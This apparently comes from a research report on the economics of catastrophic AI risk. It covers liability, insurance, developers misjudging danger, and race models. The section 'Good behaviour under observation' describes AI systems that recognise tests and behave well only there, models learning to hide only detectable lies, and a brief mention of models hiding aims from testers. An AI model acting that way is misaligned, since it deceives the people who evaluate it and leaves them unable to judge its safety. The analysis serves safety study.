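The usual economic remedy is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, explained the reasoning in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. Someone deciding whether to drive or walk to work usually weighs the benefits and drawbacks well enough, because that person bears most of them. The car's pollution is an externality, a harm that falls on others, so the driver has little reason to consider it. If AI developers had to pay for the harm they caused to outsiders,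 they would have a reason to weigh the risks and rewards for everyone.

Under ordinary negligence law, victims have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. That is difficult when nobody has settled what reasonable care with an advanced AI system involves. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* recommends strict liability for some AI harms, under which the developer pays whether or not it was careless. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when people take reasonable care.

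Shavell's model contains an awkward result for this proposal, because firms that can't pay may take more care under negligence. Take the earlier example again, and suppose that courts require the ideal spending of 1.24. A firm that owns 30 would spend only about 0.22 under strict liability, where extra care lowers the chance of having to pay but never removes it. Under negligence it would spend the full 1.24, because it would then owe nothing if an accident happened anyway. (A firm that owns 20 would still spend nothing, since negligence is cheaper for it than care.)

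This works only if courts choose the right standard. According to Trout, they mostly compare a firm with the rest of its industry, so the standard is low if the whole industry is careless. Under negligence, a careful firm also pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it may build a system that nobody should build, however carefully. Strict liability therefore seems better suited to AI, but a firm still can't pay more in damages than it has.

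Some harms would be too large for a developer to pay for afterward, so Weil proposes charging for them before they happen. Courts would award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's own losses, when a system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The award would reflect the larger risk the developer took, even though the catastrophe did not happen.

Suppose a firm has assets worth 20 and releases a system with a 1% chance of causing 1,000 in damage. The expected harm is 10, but the firm expects to pay only 1% of 20, or 0.2. Others bear the remaining 9.8. If there is also a 20% chance of a near miss that reaches court, the award would have to be 9.8/20% = 49 to cover that 9.8 on average, which is more than the firm can pay. An award of 20 would be enough only if the chance of such a near miss were about 49%.

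So the proposal works best when warnings are common and the firm is rich. A judge would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't occur, and developers would have a reason to hide their near misses. The most worrying kind of system, one that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do serious damage, might give no warning, so a court would have no earlier incident for which to punish its developer.

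### When insurance helps

Compulsory insurance gets around the firm's limited assets by collecting the money in advance. If the firm that owns 20 has to insure itself for 100, and the insurer charges a fair price for a 5% risk, the premium is 5. Going ahead is then worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, as in the base case, so the firm waits.

A judgment-proof firm wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily. Shavell's person with $30,000 would spend 70% of the premium to cover $70,000 that they could never have been made to pay. Governments could instead require every firm to hold a minimum amount of assets. But Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) warns that this may shut out some firms that ought to be allowed to operate, because a small firm may be able to pay the average cost of its accidents but not the cost of the worst one.

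Insurance has its own problem, called moral hazard, which is that people take less care when somebody else will pay. In Shavell's model, a fully insured firm takes the ideal amount of care if the insurer can observe how careful it is and adjust the premium. If the insurer can't, the firm takes no care, which is worse than having no insurance. An insurer can easily check whether a power company has installed a safety device, but not how well it trains its operators. Similarly, an insurer could check that an AI developer ran its safety tests, but would find it much harder to tell whether anyone took the results seriously.

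Trout compares many industries to find out when insurance reduces harm overall, despite moral hazard. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, but the company did not fund the research.) Trout finds that insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from rare, very large accidents that hurt people other than customers. Customers already push firms to prevent small product failures, so insurers can't add much there. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made pollution worse, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced the damage.

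Mutual insurers, which belong to the firms they insure, have the best safety record, because members benefit directly from fewer accidents and can put pressure on each other. Insurers also work harder to prevent accidents when a few of their policies are very large, since one claim could ruin them.

Insurance handles some kinds of harm badly. People injured by asbestos sued decades later, when some of the responsible firms had disappeared and the premiums no longer influenced anyone's behaviour. Insurers also struggle with dangers that nobody has thought of, as they did before the attacks of September 11, 2001. And they can save money by helping a client avoid blame rather than accidents. Some cyber insurers, for example, hire lawyers who keep damaging information out of sight. Trout favours strict liability partly because it leaves clients less room to avoid blame.

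Trout therefore proposes a narrow rule for AI. Only the few most advanced developers would have to buy insurance, and only against named catastrophes, but each would need perhaps $2 billion or more of cover. Developers could not use a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Commercial insurers would probably refuse to sell so much cover, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and would threaten to set up a compulsory pool of insurers if they didn't. Trout thinks a broad requirement with low limits and many exclusions would achieve little.

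This design is sensible for accidents that cost billions, but it helps much less with a catastrophe in this report's sense, because $2 billion is tiny next to the possible harm and no private insurer can cover extinction. Trout argues that the same precautions may prevent both, so an insurer trying to avoid a $2 billion claim would also make extinction somewhat less likely. That seems plausible for risks from weak security or rushed testing, but less convincing for a system that deceives its testers, because such a system might never cause a smaller accident for the insurer to learn from.

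### The cap on nuclear liability

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. When companies first considered building nuclear plants, they couldn't buy insurance against a serious accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited how much a plant's owner could owe the public. The cap helped attract private investment, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

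Compensation now comes in two layers. The owner buys $500 million of private insurance for its site. If that runs out, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to $158.0 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total at about $16.3 billion per accident, and the industry owes nothing beyond that.

The Act partly remedies the problem by requiring the industry to provide far more money than a single small operator might have. But it also caps L by law, because legislators wanted the industry to exist. If an accident did $100 billion of damage to the public, the owners would pay about a sixth of it. No American accident has reached the cap. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to about $71 million in payments, well within the first layer.

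The second layer resembles a proposal for AI on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025). If one leading developer caused more damage than it could pay for, the others would have to cover the rest, with riskier firms paying more. Each company would then have a financial reason to worry about its rivals' safety as well as its own.

The nuclear experience is only modestly encouraging. Congress added the shared layer in 1975, but Trout notes that the owners didn't begin policing each other effectively until after Three Mile Island. They then founded an institute that inspects plants and a mutual insurer that requires membership in the institute and uses its inspections to set premiums. The possibility of a future bill changed their behaviour less than an actual accident and regular premiums did. Owners of safe and dangerous reactors also pay essentially the same amount under the shared layer. The AI proposal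 would avoid this if someone could measure how risky each developer is.

### Developers would die too

The best objection to this view is that human extinction would kill the developers along with everyone else. They would suffer that harm whether or not a court found them liable, and bankruptcy couldn't protect them from it.

The objection is strong, but only for disasters that threaten the people running the company. Suppose those people value their lives so highly that extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 in the decision rule, or a trillion dollars. The highest risk they will accept then falls to 4/1,010, or about 0.4%, even if the company owns almost nothing. They might be more careful about extinction than about a disaster that killed a million people somewhere else. The judgment-proof problem is therefore worst for catastrophes that are too large for the company to pay for but too small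 to threaten the people in charge.

But the company's leaders would bear only part of the loss. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, extinction would cost 80 million in the units of the decision rule, before counting any future generations. Someone who weighed that whole loss against the same gains from going ahead would accept a risk of no more than about one in 20 million. (Benefits to the public, such as new medicines, would raise the limit, perhaps by a lot.) The leaders would accept a risk about 80,000 times higher, even while sincerely fearing for their own lives. They would also receive much of the reward, whereas most of the people sharing the danger would get little of it and have no say.

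Fear for one's own life also weakens under the conditions that Grace describes. It does little to restrain a 60-year-old executive if the danger is 40 years away, or an engineer who thinks that another company will build the same system next month. A founder who is certain that the system is safe will not feel this fear at all, however high the true risk is.

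## The view that developers misjudge the danger

A firm can stand to lose the full 100 in a catastrophe and still go ahead because it thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely. Suppose the true risk in the base case is 5%, as before, but the developer puts it at 1%. Going ahead then seems to be worth

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 9.9 − 1 = 8.9

which easily beats the 6 it would get by waiting. It is really worth only 4.5.

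Liability does little to correct this mistake. A developer that believes the risk is 1% will wait only if its own loss is above 390, whereas one that knew the true risk would wait if its loss were above 70. A developer that sees no risk will go ahead no matter how much a court might make it pay.

People can overestimate dangers as well as underestimate them, so it isn't obvious why the believed risk, q, should usually be below the true risk, p.

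### The most hopeful developer decides

Misjudgment can lead to a risky system being built even if developers as a group have no bias. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody. The step happens if a single member overestimates its value enough, so the group acts too often, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. It arises even among people who care only about the common good and are as likely to underestimate the step's value as to overestimate it.

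In their model, each person's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error, and a person goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Suppose five developers are considering a project whose true value is −1. Their errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the true value. A developer goes ahead only if its error is above +1, which has a 16% chance. The chance that all five refuse is 0.84^5, or 42%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%.

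| Number of developers | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The same percentages apply to the base case if developers' estimates of the risk are typically off by about 1.4 percentage points. The true risk is 5%, and a developer builds the system if it estimates the risk at less than 3.6%. The average of five developers' estimates will be close to 5%, but the lowest will average about 3.4%, and the developer who made it is the most likely to build the system.

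One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

AI companies also want profits, so the older "winner's curse" from auction theory may fit them better. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the prize was worth. Similarly, Trout argues that the company willing to build the most powerful AI fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone.

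The 58% figure assumes that the developers' errors are independent. In practice, they read the same research and test their systems in similar ways. If half of the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls to about 41%. If their errors are identical, it falls to 16%, the same as for a single developer. But in that case, if one goes ahead, all five do, and no sceptical rival is left to warn of the danger. With independent errors, the chance that all five go ahead is only about one in 10,000.

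Shared evidence can also mislead every developer in the same direction. Suppose a reassuring but mistaken result adds 0.5 to each developer's estimate, while their other errors stay independent. Each then has a 31% chance of going ahead, and the chance that at least one does rises to 84%.

Developers that use AI models to check their work may miss more errors than they realise, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so a competitor's model is a less independent check than it seems.

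Developers could avoid most of these mistakes by sharing their risk estimates. If the five average their independent estimates and act on the result, the chance that they wrongly go ahead falls from 58% to about 1%. If they take a majority vote instead, it falls to about 3%. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines.

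Developers that can't communicate can still use a safety margin, building only if they estimate that a project's value is above zero by some set amount. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best margin for a case in which projects' true values vary around zero as widely as the errors in developers' estimates. If there are four developers, each should build only if its estimate is above 1. This cuts the chance that anyone builds a project worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

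*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that rational people would already allow for the unilateralist's curse. They would reason that their decision matters only if nobody else acts, and that if everyone else has looked at the project and declined, they have probably missed something themselves. In the post's example, 15 people each form an impression that is right 75% of the time. A rational person with a favourable impression acts on it only about 15% of the time. The chance that somebody goes ahead with a bad project is then about 43%, compared with 99% if they all trusted their impressions.

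So rationality greatly reduces the risk in this example, but the remaining risk is still large. The post also cites research in which firms bid rationally in federal auctions. Firms that bid often can learn from their mistakes, though, and Trout notes that AI start-ups lack such repeated experience. An AI developer also can't easily tell whether its rivals have declined to build a dangerous system or just haven't finished it, especially if a race makes them all secretive.

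### How little a clean record proves

Firms soon learn the true rate of accidents that happen often, but a developer can be badly wrong about the risk of a catastrophe for years without seeing any sign of it.

Suppose a developer thinks the risk of disaster per release is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, so its believed risk is 3%. It then releases ten systems without a disaster. The chance of such a record is 90% if the risk is 1% and 60% if it is 5%, so the record is only weak evidence for the lower figure. The developer should lower its believed risk from 3% to about 2.6%.

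A developer that wanted 95% confidence that the risk was below the base case's limit of 3.6% would need about 81 releases without a disaster. The systems released would all have to be equally dangerous, but each new AI system tends to be more capable than the last. People can also only ever observe a record without extinctions, because nobody would survive to record one.

According to research that Trout reviews, people tend either to treat a very small chance as zero or to exaggerate it greatly. They also judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Older firms manage the risk of catastrophe better in industries that have already suffered one, but the AI industry has not yet had a major accident.

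Near misses could give developers some of the experience they lack, but Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. When luck prevents harm, managers count the event as a success and then feel safer than before.

This can reverse the decision in the base case. Suppose the developer still thinks that risks of 1% and 5% are equally likely. A system with a 5% risk produces a close call half the time, and a system with a 1% risk does so one time in ten. After a close call, the developer should raise its estimate of the risk from 3% to 4.3%, which is high enough to make it wait. A manager who notes only that no disaster occurred will lower the estimate slightly and go ahead.

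People don't always draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes research finding that people take more risks if they see a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur. In *Close encounters*, Dillon writes that some kinds of close call can also make people more careful. After Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina in 1996, researchers found no evidence that the near miss made residents ignore the next hurricane.

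Airlines learn selectively from near misses. A study using data from 1990 to 2007 found that they learned when a near miss fell into a recognised category that had already caused accidents, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015). By that standard, the break-ins by Anthropic's models gave a useful warning, because hacking is already known to cause harm. No disaster has come from a model hiding its aims from its testers, so a firm may find that behaviour easier to dismiss.

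### Wanting to believe

Bad news about a project is unpleasant long before anything goes wrong, which gives people a reason to explain it away. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, models how this spreads through an organisation. Several people work on a joint project and receive the same warning. Leaving aside the cost of effort, each person's eventual payoff is

θ[αe + (1 − α)E]

where θ is the value of the project, e is 1 if the person carries on and 0 if they stop, E is the share of colleagues who carry on, and α is the weight of the person's own choice.

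Suppose the warning is right, so that θ is −10, and α is 0.2. Someone who believes the warning and stops gets 0 if everyone else stops too. If everyone else carries on, this person still gets −10 × 0.8 = −8, and dreads it in the meantime. The more colleagues deny the warning, the larger this loss becomes and the more tempting it is to join them, because denial postpones the pain. When colleagues' overconfidence would benefit a person, their denial makes the bad news easier to accept. Bénabou also finds that staff tend to adopt their managers' beliefs, because managers' decisions affect staff more than staff decisions affect managers.

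An AI catastrophe fits the contagious case well, because an engineer who accepts the warning and resigns gives up a good job but remains in almost as much danger as before.

There is some evidence that people update in this lopsided way. Bénabou describes experiments in which people received objective information about how their IQ ranked against other people's. They adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news and more accurately after good news. Some paid to avoid learning their exact score. These experiments concern people's opinions of themselves, so they are only indirect evidence about how engineers judge a technology.

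Research on the 2008 financial crisis found that mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. If the managers had known they were passing a bad risk to other people, they would presumably have kept their own money out of housing. The banks that sold these securities also kept many of them. Their analysts understood fairly well how much the banks would lose if house prices fell (L in the decision rule), but their estimate of the probability of a fall (q) was far too low.

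The people who run AI companies may also be more hopeful than average to begin with. Trout cites research showing that founders of technology start-ups are unusually optimistic, overconfident and willing to take risks. Venture capitalists encourage these traits because they make most of their money from a few enormous successes.

Hiring can have the same effect without anyone deceiving themselves. Suppose the true risk is 5%, and experts' estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 10%. If only those who put it below 3.6% are willing to work on the system, the staff's average estimate will be 1.8%. A manager who consults the whole staff will find that they all think the system is safe enough. When someone loses confidence and resigns, the staff's average estimate of the risk falls.

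Real companies are less uniform than this. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI debate future models, which suggests that managers there can hear pessimistic views inside their own companies.

A low estimate of the danger isn't proof of wishful thinking. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out the reasoning of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks. He argues that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures. If AI systems try to manipulate people, for example, a personal AI assistant could block the attempts as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so that nobody keeps a decisive lead. He may be wrong, but his critics have to show where the argument fails, not just point out that he would like it to be true. Someone could make the same complaint about people who have built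 careers on warning of disaster.

### Good behaviour under observation

Test results don't depend on anyone's hopes, but they may still make an AI system look safer than it is. Carlsmith points out that a system with aims of its own might deliberately appear safe if passing the test would help it achieve those aims. Engineers are used to testing things like planes, which may have hidden faults but don't change their behavior to pass a test.

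He gives an example involving simulated organisms much simpler than any modern AI system. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop them from reproducing too fast, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. When Ofria varied the test to make it harder to recognise, they evolved to vary their behaviour at random, and so passed some of the time. Ofria's method kept any organism that passed the test, for whatever reason, so this happened without the organisms intending to fool anyone.

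Training can go wrong in a similar way. Carlsmith suggests that penalising a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that developers would detect.

A short calculation shows how far this could push q below p. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system is misaligned and will cause a catastrophe. The developer assumes that a misaligned system would fail its safety test half the time and that a safe one would always pass. After one pass, it lowers its risk estimate from 5% to 2.6% and is ready to go ahead. After five passes, its estimate is below 0.2%. But if a misaligned system can recognise the tests and behave well in all of them, safe and misaligned systems alike will pass, so the true risk is still 5% and each additional test makes the developer's estimate less accurate.

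Some tests mislead developers even when the system isn't deceiving them. A system has more real influence after release than in the laboratory, and developers can't fully reproduce that influence in a test without granting it. A sophisticated enough system might also notice the difference between a test and release.

Carlsmith expects early systems to deceive people clumsily, much as small children do, so developers should have some chance to practise catching them, perhaps with help from other AI systems. But he thinks these failures could become rarer as systems improve, whether or not anyone has fixed the cause, because a more capable system can better predict which behaviour its developers will catch. The developers would then see fewer problems with each new model and might conclude that the earlier problems came from a lack of intelligence.

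### Reckless firms and incompetent ones

Overconfident developers may be less dangerous than they seem. A firm that is careless about safety may also be careless about engineering, and its systems might then be too weak to cause a catastrophe.

This view has some merit. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study AI systems that pursue a fixed goal which doesn't fully capture what people want. They prove that, under certain conditions, such systems cause catastrophes when they are very capable, while simple or even random behaviour is safe. Carlsmith thinks that socially responsible developers tend to have more talent and resources, which would help keep them ahead.

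In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument and reply that cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, because of flaws that the two say managers knew about and played down. Both companies are still giants in very competitive industries. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to xAI, which won a contract from the US Department of Defense in the same month that its model Grok made the "MechaHitler" posts.

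The examples show that a reckless company can be successful. They are weaker evidence that companies misjudge danger, because Volkswagen cheated deliberately and, on this account, Boeing's managers knew about the flaws. Both companies had decades of engineering experience, so their survival doesn't show that a careless newcomer could catch up with the leaders.

But a careless newcomer may not need to catch up with the leaders to be dangerous. Carlsmith expects more and more organisations to become able to build powerful systems after the first ones do. If a reckless firm's incompetence only slows it down, the danger is delayed by a few years, which helps only if other people use the time to prepare.

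Yudkowsky and Soares think even the more cautious companies are reckless. They criticise Anthropic for changing its voluntary safety commitments at the last minute when it can't meet them, and say that observers are "grading on a curve". This judgement relies on their view that nobody could build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with anything like modern methods and avoid a catastrophe. If they are right, every developer that goes ahead is badly underestimating p. Someone who puts the risk at 5% would see a much larger difference between careful and careless firms.

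### Developers who have heard the warnings

AI companies have been warned about the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* thought that five of the 24 risks they considered would each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. A developer that regularly hears such warnings, and knows about the winner's curse and wishful thinking, could adjust its estimate of the danger upward.

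The adjustment is easy only if the developer knows how large its errors are. In the example of the five developers, the lowest estimate of a 5% risk was about 3.4% on average, so the developer with the lowest estimate should add about 1.6 percentage points and wait. If errors are typically twice as large, it should add about 3.2 points. Frequent bidders can work out the right correction from past auctions, but AI developers have no past catastrophes to calculate it from.

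General warnings may also fail to change a developer's opinion of its own system. Trout describes a common form of optimism in which people judge the average risk correctly but believe their own is lower. An executive can sincerely say that AI might destroy humanity and still think that their own company's next model won't. In Tan's model, this belief can even make a worried developer move faster, because the worse a catastrophe would be, the more reason the developer has to finish before a rival it considers less safe.

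Firms can protect themselves better by making rules before they need them. Bénabou explains that organisations protect whistleblowers and appoint devil's advocates in advance because everyone may prefer to ignore bad news once it arrives. Similarly, before training a system, a developer could decide which test results would make it stop. But a company can rewrite a voluntary rule just when the rule was supposed to help, and the commitments that Yudkowsky and Soares accuse Anthropic of changing were voluntary.

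Some developers go ahead even though they don't appear to underestimate the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10–25%. That figure covers AI as a whole. But a developer in the base case that put the risk from its own system at even 10% would go ahead only if success were worth more than about 18 instead of 10, if its own loss were smaller, or if waiting were less attractive. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, but has indicated that he joined the race because he believes it would happen without him.

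## The view that competition makes developers accept known danger

A developer can judge the danger correctly and still go ahead because it expects a rival to do so. For example, two rivals might both be copies of the firm that owns only $20 billion. Going ahead creates a 5% risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both firms, and the risk is the same whether one or both go ahead.

If both wait, each gets 6, as before. A firm that goes ahead alone gets 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. If both go ahead, they split the gain of 10, and each gets 0.95 × 5 − 1 = 3.75. A firm that waits while its rival goes ahead keeps a small share of the market, worth 1, and still faces the risk, so it gets 0.95 × 1 − 1 = −0.05.

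| What the firm gets | The rival waits | The rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The firm waits | 6 | −0.05 |
| The firm goes ahead | 8.5 | 3.75 |

Each firm does better by going ahead, whatever its rival does, so both go ahead and get 3.75 each, when they could have had 6 each if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier two-firm base case, each firm could lose 100, and it did best to wait if its rival waited. Here each firm has so little to lose that it would go ahead even if it knew its rival would wait.

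Both firms judge the situation correctly, and both would gladly sign a contract that forced them to wait. Some real executives have expressed similar views. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce one (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

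### Cutting corners to finish first

Real developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

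A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all n teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by 1/µ times that amount. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, because it gets s rather than s(1 − e). But the cut also makes its own victories more dangerous, which costs it 1/n times the amount. The gain and the cost balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives

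s = µ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With µ = 1 and two bitter rivals (e = 1), each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With five bitter rivals, 80% of races do. If the two rivals were half as hostile, they would take no risks.

The parameter µ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, the most capable team usually wins even if it is careful, so teams gain little from taking risks. People can't do much to change µ because it depends mainly on the technology. They could, however, favour lines of research in which cutting corners brings little advantage. They have more influence over enmity, which teams can reduce by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging.

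The most surprising result is that safety depends on what the teams know about each other's capability. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety because they have little chance otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, and its payoff would also be s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It therefore stays behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so a leader with a narrow lead has to keep its safety low to stay ahead.

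Setting µ to 2 in the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The risk is lowest in every row when teams have no information about capabilities. Extra teams make these races more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to win against more teams.

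### When openness helps

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), traces the case for keeping AI companies' progress secret, which these results seem to support, to two extreme assumptions.

One assumption is that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, so a small cut in safety can decide a race between closely matched teams. Emery and colleagues let luck play a part, and vary how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead raises a team's chance of winning. In their model of two teams, publishing both teams' capabilities makes them compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety more if they discover they are close. Public information is more dangerous than private information only if the race is highly decisive, and is often safer in more moderate races.

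The other assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's system can do harm too, the race becomes more dangerous, because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions. Each team also has a reason to rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own.

The advice to keep progress secret holds only for highly decisive races, such as one in which a company could win the entire market by releasing its system a week earlier. If customers can easily switch to a better product the following month, the race is less decisive, and rivals may be safer when they can see each other's progress.

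The paper's historical example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and he privately urged the government to allow more time for calculations and tests. American leaders didn't know how close Germany was to building its own bomb, which was a reason not to delay. But the paper notes that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, so fear of a rival can't fully explain those risks, even if it may have started the race.

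### The most reckless rival sets the limit

Another of the project's leaders, Arthur Compton, said he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, calls this precision "pure fantasy", because the physicists could easily have been using the wrong model. They miscalculated the yield of a later hydrogen bomb, which was two and a half times what they expected. A realistic estimate of the risk might have been 1%, and it is much less obvious that the bomb was worth that risk.

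In Polborn's model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology, for example by limiting what an AI system may do without permission. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and more dangerous. If any player loosens its restrictions past an unknown threshold, a catastrophe kills everyone. The risk depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions, because that player would cross the threshold first.

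This gives every other player a reason to loosen its restrictions too. If a rival already allows its system to do more, a cautious player can catch up and gain strength without adding to the danger. All players therefore end up with equally loose restrictions, even if some care much more about survival than others.

A shared limit lasts only if no player wants to exceed it, and the player most tempted to exceed it is the one who cares most about winning relative to avoiding a catastrophe. The most reckless player's preferences therefore determine which limits can last, and a cautious player can't hold the others back by setting an example.

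Polborn works through an example in which the risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. In the safest equilibrium, the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 / [1 + N²(1 + w/N) / ((N − 1)αw)]

Here N is the number of players, and w is what winning is worth to the most reckless one, on a scale where a catastrophe counts as −1. The parameter α measures how strongly the contest favours the more powerful technology. A player whose technology is 10% more powerful than a rival's has about 1.3 times the rival's chance of winning if α is 3, and about 17 times if α is 30.

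Suppose that w is 0.1, so even the most reckless player fears a catastrophe ten times as much as it wants to win. The formula gives:

| Number of players | Risk when α = 3 | Risk when α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

With two players and α = 30, each expects a payoff of about −0.39, but would get about 0.05 if both kept their restrictions tight enough to be completely safe. These figures are for the best case, since there is always another equilibrium in which everyone drops all restrictions.

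A single reckless player greatly increases the risk. If both players valued winning at only 0.01 and α were 3, the risk would be about 0.7%. If one of them instead valued winning at 0.1, the risk would rise to 6.7%, and the cautious player would loosen its restrictions as much as the reckless one.

The table also shows that, if w is no more than 1, the danger is greatest when only two players compete. A player that loosens its restrictions slightly is more likely to beat one rival than nine. Its loss in a catastrophe is almost the same however many rivals it has, because a player who dies is no better off when more rivals die too. But an additional developer brings no new danger of its own in this model, unlike in the unilateralist's curse, where each developer can make its own mistake about the risk.

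### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

Polborn later reached a less favourable conclusion about extra competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to reach AGI first, but has less left for safety. When the same total resources are spread among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

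They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race.

A variation on the two-firm game shows how this is possible. Suppose that n firms go ahead and split the gain of 10, and a firm that stays out gets nothing if the others succeed. The risk is still 5%, and every firm loses 20 in a catastrophe. Each firm that goes ahead gets

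9.5/n − 1

With nine firms, each firm's payoff from racing is slightly above zero, and with ten it is −0.05. But a firm that drops out gets −1, because the other nine will create the same risk without it. All ten firms therefore keep racing, even though each would be better off if AGI were impossible. In the paper's model, the danger also grows as firms are added, because firms shift money from safety to speed.

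Dziuda explained the firms' reasoning in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work. Firms that leave the race still suffer from any catastrophe the others cause, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some executives warn about extinction while spending billions on AI, and why they ask for regulation. A rule that binds every competitor lets a firm spend more on safety without falling behind, so even a selfish firm might want one.

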